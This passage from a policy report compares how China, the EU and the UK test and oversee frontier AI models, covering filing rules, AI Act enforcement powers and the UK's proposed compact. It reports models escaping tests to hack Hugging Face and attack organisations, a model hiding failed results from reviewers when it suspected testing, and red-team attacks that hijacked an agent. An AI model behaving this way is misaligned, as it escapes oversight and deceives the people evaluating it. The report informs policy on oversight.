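China has clearly endorsed testing in official policy documents, but it has not said who should do it. The Initiative and the Action Plan say what "we" should establish, which could mean each government at home or all governments together. Both texts emphasize sovereignty, so national systems are the more natural reading.

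The words "reviewed, monitored, and traced" come closest to the language of verification. They describe a quality developers should build into AI, and the text doesn't identify the reviewer. A system that Chinese regulators can monitor would presumably also be easier for foreign regulators to monitor, so the phrase is compatible with outside checks, though it doesn't call for them.

"Traceability" is the easiest of these terms to misread. An article on the Action Plan in China Daily describes it as a way of supervising an AI service throughout its life, while Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology, explaining the Framework in the same newspaper, connects it with labelling what AI produces. A label can show that a video came from an AI system, but not how many chips trained the system or whether the training broke an agreement. An arms control specialist may instead take "traceability"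 to mean following chips from factory to data centre.

Mutual recognition of safety assessments is probably the proposal with the most potential. If a Brazilian institute tested a model and Malaysia accepted the result, the developer would not need to repeat the test. Malaysia would then be relying on Brazil's word, which is roughly what a verifier tries to avoid. Before agreeing, though, Malaysia would want to know what the testers did and how well, and might ask to watch. Recognition could therefore lead to shared methods and perhaps to joint testing. The Action Plan lists mutual recognition, along with joint laboratories and training, as one way for leading AI countries to help developing ones. It does not suggest that China and the United States could assess each other's models.

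### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization in July 2025, at the Shanghai conference where China published the Action Plan. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its treaty on July 16, 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Fudan University (2026) reported that at least seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on July 31.

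The organization's purposes include spreading access to AI and addressing AI risks together. In Magliveras's summary, its functions are mostly those of a forum and a development agency, such as matching suppliers of AI with countries that want it, building skills, coordinating strategies and standards, and supporting open-source work. The treaty confines the organization to civilian AI, which would seriously limit any future inspection role because civilian and military work can share a data centre.

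Magliveras thinks the organization might produce binding principles without another treaty. Its council seeks consensus but can fall back on a two-thirds vote of members present. If all 29 original signatories joined, 20 would make a quorum and 14 of those could pass a decision. On paper, this protects sovereignty less than the consensus rule China recommends elsewhere, but a country that disliked a decision could leave on a year's notice.

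Founding this body is somewhat at odds with calling the UN the main channel. The organization operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although one of its functions is to bring its work closer to the UN's, and the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. Because membership is open to every state, China can say the group is not exclusive, even if some states decide not to join.

### How China checks its own companies

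China's domestic checks are considerably more demanding than its diplomacy. Seven agencies led by the CAC issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023 and bind companies. A TC260 document of February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, supplied the tests, and a national standard has since built on it. Under the 2024 version, a company takes these steps before launching a chatbot:

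1. It works out whether it must file. The duty falls on generative AI services for the mainland Chinese public that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which covers most general chatbots. Companies that develop a model without offering it to the public are exempt.
2. It assesses its training data, either alone or with a hired assessor. Staff examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. The company may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful.
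3. It tests the model's answers. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90 per cent of the answers must pass.
4. It tests what the model declines to answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The second group includes questions on China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by avoiding those subjects altogether.
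5. It files the results with the provincial office of the CAC, along with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords. Officials review the papers and try out the service for themselves.
6. The provincial office passes the file to the national CAC. If the CAC accepts it, the service receives a filing number and joins a public list, which had 302 entries at the end of 2024.

Officials sometimes carry out these audits in person. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that a special team had come to the office and done the audit in a conference room.

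The Chinese government is willing to inspect its companies before they release a product to the public, and to hold the product back. On the scale used here, China has endorsed outside testing by its own regulator in binding rules, while the US government's equivalent remains voluntary. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, also commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

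The tests are a much weaker check on catastrophic danger. Of the 31 risks, 17 concern discrimination or content that violates "core socialist values", and the rest include unfair business practices and breaches of privacy. None involves testing whether a model could help design a pathogen or evade its operators. Unreleased models are also exempt, so a company can use them internally without filing anything. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, also writing in DigiChina, describes China's requirements for the underlying models as modest. Sheehan and Singer judge that China's ability to evaluate frontier risks lags behind America's.

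None of this means that China would welcome foreign inspectors, who might take what they learned home to a rival. The filing documents alone would be sensitive, because their lists of blocked keywords and forbidden questions show what the Communist Party censors. Sheehan and Singer describe a deeper reason, the party's fear that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's". Foreign audits would give outsiders part of the control over AI that the party strengthens through domestic audits.

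US export rules of January 2026 require certain chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing. Researchers at Fudan University report in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) that this increased Chinese concern about tampering and back doors. They also argue that accepting one-sided testing could mean recognising US authority over the supply chain. The researchers don't speak for the Chinese government. Reciprocal testing would answer their objection about authority, but not the fear of tampering.

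If the Chinese government ever agreed to verification, the staff who now examine chatbots could test for dangerous abilities under an international rule. Foreign observers could see those tests but not the political ones.

### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 Xi raised the danger of losing control over future technologies at a study session of the Politburo, the party's senior leadership. In July he publicly applied this concern to AI, calling for laws, "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", and measures to "forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). Arcesati believes this was his first known reference to loss of control in AI specifically. Lu was struck by how prominently Xi placed the subject, because Chinese leaders used to leave safety for the end of a speech or include it in a list.

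Leaders' remarks rank low on the scale of form, but a speech by Xi probably deserves more weight because Chinese officials and companies treat such speeches as guidance. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected this one to lead to more pre-release testing of models' abilities and stricter rules on what companies may release.

Xi then took the message to President Trump, saying at the White House on September 24 that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, The Business Times reported. According to the Chinese account of their private talks, quoted at length in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi proposed that they jointly prevent the misuse of AI and "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". That last phrase is hard to reconcile with verification, which is a way of guarding against each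 other. During the visit, the two countries also agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer contact and coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, according to a Russian-language report by the state news agency Xinhua, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Earlier that day, Xi had presented AI to Asia-Pacific leaders mainly as a source of growth. In the passage on innovation in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*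 (2026), he urged its "broad application" and an open ecosystem.

On November 3, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised to move faster on AI legislation and to write safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to the news site ifeng. This is an official policy statement, but it will not be binding until a law is passed.

*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that the most advanced models were already showing signs of slipping free of human constraints and that runaway self-improvement could endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considered this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. An earlier essay in the journal, published in July, treated human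 control more broadly, as a matter of preserving human judgement and power, according to Arcesati. A journal essay is not binding, but the party's editors are unlikely to print such a warning if the leadership considers the danger imaginary.

China did not soften its objection to blocs. In mid-November the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). This is the kind of exclusive group that China opposes under the standard its foreign ministry published in 2023. China would object to an American verification proposal on the same grounds if it came from such a group, or if access to chips depended on accepting it.

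### Openness to limits, or diplomacy among developing countries

On one reading, Beijing is preparing for mutual limits on AI. The best evidence is that its warnings are aimed partly at a domestic audience. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the Framework was written mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, which makes it more likely to reflect what officials think. The same argument applies to the *Qiushi* essay. Lu also sees a possible opening. While Chinese models lagged, decision makers saw the dangers as remote. Now that the models are near the frontier, Lu thinks Beijing recognises that credible global leadership means engaging with concerns other countries share, though it remains unclear whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. As Chinese models become more capable, some of the danger may also come from them, and if Beijing fears its own systems, it has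 a reason to want restraint both at home and from its rival.

The other reading is that China talks about governance mainly to win support abroad. In the July speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years, AI cooperation centres for six regional groupings, and access for 30 countries to an AI-powered weather-warning system. DigiChina's Johanna Costigan sees an effort to recruit support "from the far larger rest" of the world outside the West. Schaefer sees the new organization as an attempt to compete with the United States over AI governance and to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. On this view, China's real message is equal rights and opposition to technology denial, and endorsing human control requires no concessions because everyone agrees with it.

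Chinese commentators make the same accusation against the United States. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026), wrote before the September summit that Washington was using the talks to push rules that would put other nations at a permanent disadvantage, and that China only wanted a fairer voice.

The two readings are compatible, and each fits some of the texts better than others. The new organization looks like development diplomacy, because it mostly deals with access and has no means of verifying anything. The Framework and the *Qiushi* essay are hard to explain that way, because few officials in Africa or Latin America will read them. So the concern about losing control is probably sincere, but such concern can lead a government to tighten controls at home without seeking an agreement abroad. Sheehan and Singer found that China still gave more weight to development than to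 risk, in both words and practice, though they wrote before the 2026 warnings.

China has also not proposed a limit that inspectors could check. To verify that AI is "under human control", they would need a more definite standard, such as a threshold of computing power, a list of forbidden abilities or a test that every model must pass. China could reject a cap that froze each country's compute at its present level, because the cap would preserve America's advantage and China claims an equal right to develop AI. A duty to test every frontier model for the same dangers before release would treat both countries alike and would resemble something China already asks of its own companies.

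## What the European Union has said and put into law

The European Union's position, which it has put into binding law, is that a public authority should be able to demand documents from any AI developer that wants to do business in Europe, and test its models, wherever the developer has its headquarters. Neither the US federal government nor the Chinese government has yet imposed comparable duties on developers over catastrophic risks such as loss of control. But the EU's law applies to companies rather than governments, and it may not cover models still in testing.

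### The case for legal powers

EU law treats an AI model much as it treats a machine or a medicine. Any company may sell these products in the single market if they meet common rules and regulators can check that they do. The rules also apply to foreign makers, because a dangerous product does the same harm wherever it comes from. The European Commission, the EU's executive, applies this reasoning to AI through the AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) presents the Act as a source of confidence for people and businesses as AI grows more capable.

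The Commission also had reason to argue that voluntary access is unreliable after Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed Washington in April 2026. OpenAI voluntarily gave the Commission access to a new model. Anthropic declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos before the end of the summer. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that requests for information and access "will become mandatory" from August 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model only months later, according to Euronews' *The EU got access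 to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

### How the AI Act works for general-purpose models

Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, carry heavier duties. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces the rules in this order:

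1. **Classification.** The Act presumes systemic risk once a developer has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's reporting rule. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* lists the size of the model, its training data and its number of users among the criteria.
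2. **Notification.** The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that the model is, exceptionally, not a systemic risk.
3. **Continuing duties.** The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.
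4. **Requests for information.** The AI Office can demand documents. It prefers to begin with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "a first tool of choice".
5. **Evaluation.** If the documents are not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives the terms, which include access to source code.
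6. **Corrective measures.** The Commission can require safeguards, restrict the model's sale, or order the developer to withdraw or recall it.
7. **Fines.** The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). A developer that refuses a request for information can be liable to a fine for the refusal alone.

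Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission's evaluation power extends beyond source code. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". It can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise, a developer could read the test questions and adjust its model to pass them.

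With this access, the AI Office could determine with some confidence whether the model under test is the one in service and what that model can do. Those are two of a verifier's four questions. For the other two, which chips a developer owns and everything those chips have run, the Office would still depend largely on what the developer declared.

### An example from outside Europe

Suppose a company in Singapore plans to train a model on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁸. It would reach the threshold in

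10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

The company plans a 60-day run of roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. It knows this before the run starts, so if it intends to sell the model in Europe, its two weeks to notify the Commission begin then, and the Commission learns of the model long before release. The company must also appoint a representative in the EU.

Suppose the company releases the model, and outside researchers find that it gives useful help with making a pathogen. The AI Office asks for the company's test results and receives a vague answer. The Office can then demand access to the model, stating its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline. The company may object that one of the experts appointed to evaluate the model isn't independent, but it may not obstruct their work. If the case is urgent and the Commission finds a likely infringement, it can keep the model off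 the market before opening formal proceedings.

If the Commission moves towards a fine, the company has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, or 3 per cent of turnover. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3 per cent would be only €6 million, so the maximum fine would be €15 million.

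The company could avoid all of this by never offering the model in the EU. The Commission's leverage therefore depends on how much a company wants European customers, and it is weakest over a model that the company keeps for its own research.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act states its duties briefly, so independent experts drafted a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to spell them out. Signing the Code is voluntary and is a recognised way to show compliance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

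A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter sends the AI Office a framework explaining how it manages such risks. For each new model, it also sends a report on the risks it found, its tests and its safeguards, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model is released, so the European system is less strict at release than China's filing system.

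The chapter also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A company has two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. The company must also decide who within it is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles, including one for assurance, and treats giving each role enough staff, money and computing power as part of the commitment.

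Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models, in addition to their own testing. A company need not use outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, or if the company looked for qualified evaluators in good time and found none. After release, the company must give some outside evaluators free access to the model for further study.

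The developer chooses the evaluator and usually pays for the work, as with the auditors in the American accord. The AI Office is trying to protect evaluators' independence with a scoring system, which it discussed with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Independence is better protected in the Commission's own evaluations, because the Commission appoints the experts and considers any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

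The EU may turn to embedded evaluators next. On November 27, 2026, the AI Office invited proposals for a workshop on giving outsiders "employee-like access" to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* includes questions about whether evaluators should see models that a company uses only internally, what they may publish, and when a company may delay publication. The AI Office has not endorsed requiring companies to admit embedded evaluators, but such a requirement is compatible with its position, since its own evaluators can already ask for the same level of access as an employee.

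### Who signed and who refused

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. Microsoft also signed the whole Code in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach.

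Meta did not sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, were not on the first list of signatories that August.

Neither refusal was aimed mainly at outside testing. xAI accepted the chapter that requires it, and Meta later agreed to hire an external auditor under President Trump's accord of September 2026. Kaplan's complaint was closer to the administration's, that European rules burden developers too heavily. The Act binds even companies that don't sign. In its guidelines, the Commission warns that these companies may face more requests for information and access, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

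### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties they enforce and just after two serious incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. One of Anthropic's Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Commission officials said on July 31 that they were already talking to both companies, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

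The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their heavier duties. In an interview described in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission had recently been in close dialogue with them.

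The Commission's tone hardened in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission had not previously publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

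In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed afterwards. The panel contributed some of the questions.

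Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The EU's most intrusive powers therefore remain largely a threat. That threat did lead OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions that voluntary disclosure had left open, but the Commission still has to judge whether their answers are true.

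Staffing may limit how far the EU can go in evaluating AI models. The unit that evaluates them had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Two other EU bodies, ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre, are testing Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, alongside American and European ones (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*).

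The AI Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, delayed some of the AI Act's rules, but Lawfare found that the delay did not affect the AI Office's powers to request information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and order measures. General-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The delayed rules cover "high-risk" systems, a separate category that includes uses such as hiring. They will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package also banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual content.

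### Where the law stops

The outcome of the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on an exemption. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin cites lawyers who think the exemption covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggest instead that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

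If the lawyers are right, Europe's checks are weakest while a model is being tested, when the danger may be greatest because the model may not yet have the safeguards it will have on release. China's filing rules have the same gap. The draft SAFE AI Act would close this gap for American developers.

The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. The AI Office therefore has no authority over a system that a company builds only for an army. If a company sells a chatbot to the public and also licenses it to an army, the public version is still subject to the Act.

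National security is the responsibility of each member state under the EU's treaties. An international agreement covering military AI would therefore probably need the individual consent of France, Germany and the other member states, and the AI Office could not inspect their armed forces to verify that they were complying.

The Act also does not give the EU any right to check another government. The AI Office can examine a model that DeepSeek or OpenAI offers in Europe, but not one that a Chinese or American agency trains for its own use. This report therefore counts the Act as domestic oversight, though it extends unusually far to foreign companies.

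### Hardware and international checks

The AI Act does not require chip registries, location verification or on-chip controls, and developers report their own compute figures. In an open letter, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask EU leaders to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute and test results, and to back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

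EU leaders have said more about international rules. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called in September for pacing frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). After the American midterm elections in November, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement. Virkkunen said the EU was working through the G7, the G20 and the UN because incidents like the Hugging Face hack often cross borders. These remarks support common rules but do not describe how one government would check another, so the EU's position allows for mutual verification without endorsing it.

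Under such an agreement, the AI Office could probably run the tests on models sold in Europe. Sharing the results would be harder because the Commission must protect the business secrets it obtains from developers. It might be able to tell the Chinese government that an American model had passed, but not be free to hand over the evidence.

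## What the United Kingdom has said

The British government argues that a state needs its own technical experts who can test frontier models, and that a middle power can get rivals to agree on shared principles. It has one of the world's most experienced state testing teams, but it has given that team no legal power over developers. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement under which independent experts could check developers. His proposal does not mention governments checking each other.

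### Expertise at home, brokerage abroad

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month it hosted the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park. The founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argues that governments needed to understand the technology better to make effective policy. Without its own testers, a government would have to rely on developers for information about their own products. In the same document, the government says it expects the Institute's evidence to "lay the foundations for technically grounded international governance".

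Ministers also make an economic case. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told a committee of the UK Parliament in February 2026 that Britain would gain from AI only if people trusted it enough to adopt it.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that most of the leading models are developed by companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Burnham has responded to this weakness with diplomacy. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September he presented Britain as an honest broker that could use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to arrange a global agreement.

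If Britain acted as a broker, its respected testers would let it offer technical expertise as well as a place to meet. But they work closely with the US government and with Britain's own defence scientists, so the Chinese government may not see them as neutral.

### How the AI Security Institute works

The government renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), a minister told MPs that the new name better reflected what the team had always done. AISI studies security risks from AI, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and freedom of speech are outside its remit. The minister also said that AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

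AISI tests models before and after release, in what Narayan called "voluntary collaboration" with developers. It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to his answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they are not legally binding.

A test of safeguards that AISI carried out alongside its American counterpart, CAISI, shows how much access a willing developer can give. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported on the work in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI's own account describes its part:

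- **The British test.** From May 2025, AISI's testers tried to get around the protections that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.
- **The American test.** CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. By combining them with a way of hijacking the agent, an attacker could take control of the systems it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

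This was useful security work, and it shows that testers from two allied governments can examine the same product. It did not verify compliance with a rule, because OpenAI had not accepted a standard the product had to meet. OpenAI also decided for itself what to do about the weaknesses.

AISI publishes many of its findings. In spring 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. AISI has also published work on whether models would sabotage safety research.

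Its later test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra raises a problem for any verifier, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in normal use. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports that the model suspected it was being examined in 85 per cent of runs and hid failed results from reviewers. More access gives testers more ways to look for this problem but doesn't remove it.

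### What happens when a developer declines

AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. If a developer refuses, AISI can study the model as any customer could, but only once it has been released to the public.

Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 report in which the Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee believed this broke an agreement made at the Bletchley summit. According to Wired-Gov, it asked the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models. This could embarrass a developer but would not give testers access to its models.

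The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was still concerned about this in November 2026. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. If AISI concludes that a new model gives dangerous help with cyberattacks and the developer thinks its safeguards are adequate, AISI can warn ministers, but it has no power to stop the release, under its access agreement or otherwise. In the same situation, the EU's AI Office could restrict the model's sale.

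Under the voluntary approach, a developer can show AISI unfinished work, which the EU's powers may not cover, without worrying that the institute will fine it. But a company under commercial pressure can withdraw its cooperation just when testers most need it.

### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He called for nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

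His warning drew on a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), which the government published the same day. AISI's leaders wrote that there was no known way to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. As Faisal reports, they believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee it, but said they were highly uncertain.

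Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four "guardrails". The table shows what the government's text specifies about each.

| Guardrail | Who would do what | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | "We" can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | Who "we" are, and what would count as proof of control |
| Disclosure | Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly | Which incidents, how quickly, and whether governments would warn each other |
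| Independent checks | "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks" | Who chooses and pays the experts, and what they may see |
| Public benefit | AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors" | Who would judge this, and how |

On the scale used here, Britain has endorsed outside testing and incident reporting by companies, in an official policy statement. The statement describes only checks on developers. It is compatible with an incident channel between governments, but does not cover checks by one state on another or embedded evaluators.

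The sentence about independent experts would allow several very different systems. Under a weak version, each developer would hire its own auditor, much as six American companies have already promised President Trump they will. A stronger version might let an international panel choose the experts and send them to any developer in a G20 country. The panel could then send a British tester to a Chinese laboratory, which would come much closer to verification between states. This vagueness could help Britain get signatures while leaving the hardest question for later.

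Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other governments. If Kenya, for instance, asked AISI to test a model before Kenyan hospitals used it, it would get evidence from someone other than the developer without building its own institute. Kenya would still have to trust Britain's testers, and AISI would need the developer's agreement for anything beyond ordinary access.

AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, and these may fill some of the gaps. Burnham hopes for agreement at the November 2027 summit but accepts that governments may need to start on safeguards sooner, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, lists four obstacles: American reservations, Chinese ambitions,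 pressure from technology companies and the tight timetable.

The American reservations are probably the most serious of these. The United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, and the group works by consensus. A statement that humans must control AI should be easier to agree on, since President Xi says the same. That commitment would be much more demanding if the compact also set out how to check it.

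### Whether to pass an AI bill first

The governing Labour Party promised "binding regulation" in its 2024 manifesto for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The government had introduced no such legislation by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The government had gained powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make some rules on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them.

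In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee, made up of MPs and peers, argued that existing law is patchy, that no single body coordinates it, and that powerful developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. It also called for a ban on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties for companies that damage human rights. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that the regulator should have "the teeth to ensure enforcement".

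That committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, so a bill on its model would not necessarily give AISI access to frontier models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee addressed frontier models more directly in November. It listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, and a power to halt deployment. As well as national law, it wants Britain to help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

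The government generally thinks regulators should deal with most AI systems at the "point of use", as Narayan put it in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A medicines regulator, for example, would deal with a diagnostic tool, and a financial regulator with a system that approves loans. These regulators know their industries, and a rule written for one use need not burden the others. The weakness of this approach is that a model can be dangerous before anyone uses it commercially, as the Hugging Face hack showed.

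After that incident, the government announced a team to respond to emergencies involving AI agents, according to Rough. Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, asked in a letter to Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month, Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

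Burnham was clearer about his priorities on November 30, when he indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation. A reasonable argument for this order is that most frontier developers are abroad, and a shared standard would spare them conflicting national rules. A British law might also become outdated if the G20 agreed on something different a year later.

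But the EU has shown that a government can place duties on foreign developers that want to sell there, though Britain's smaller market would give it less leverage. If a bill has to wait until after the November 2027 summit, Parliament is unlikely to pass one before 2028, and AISI would depend on goodwill until then. Britain would also be asking other countries to accept independent checks that it has not made compulsory at home.

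### Public money and chips

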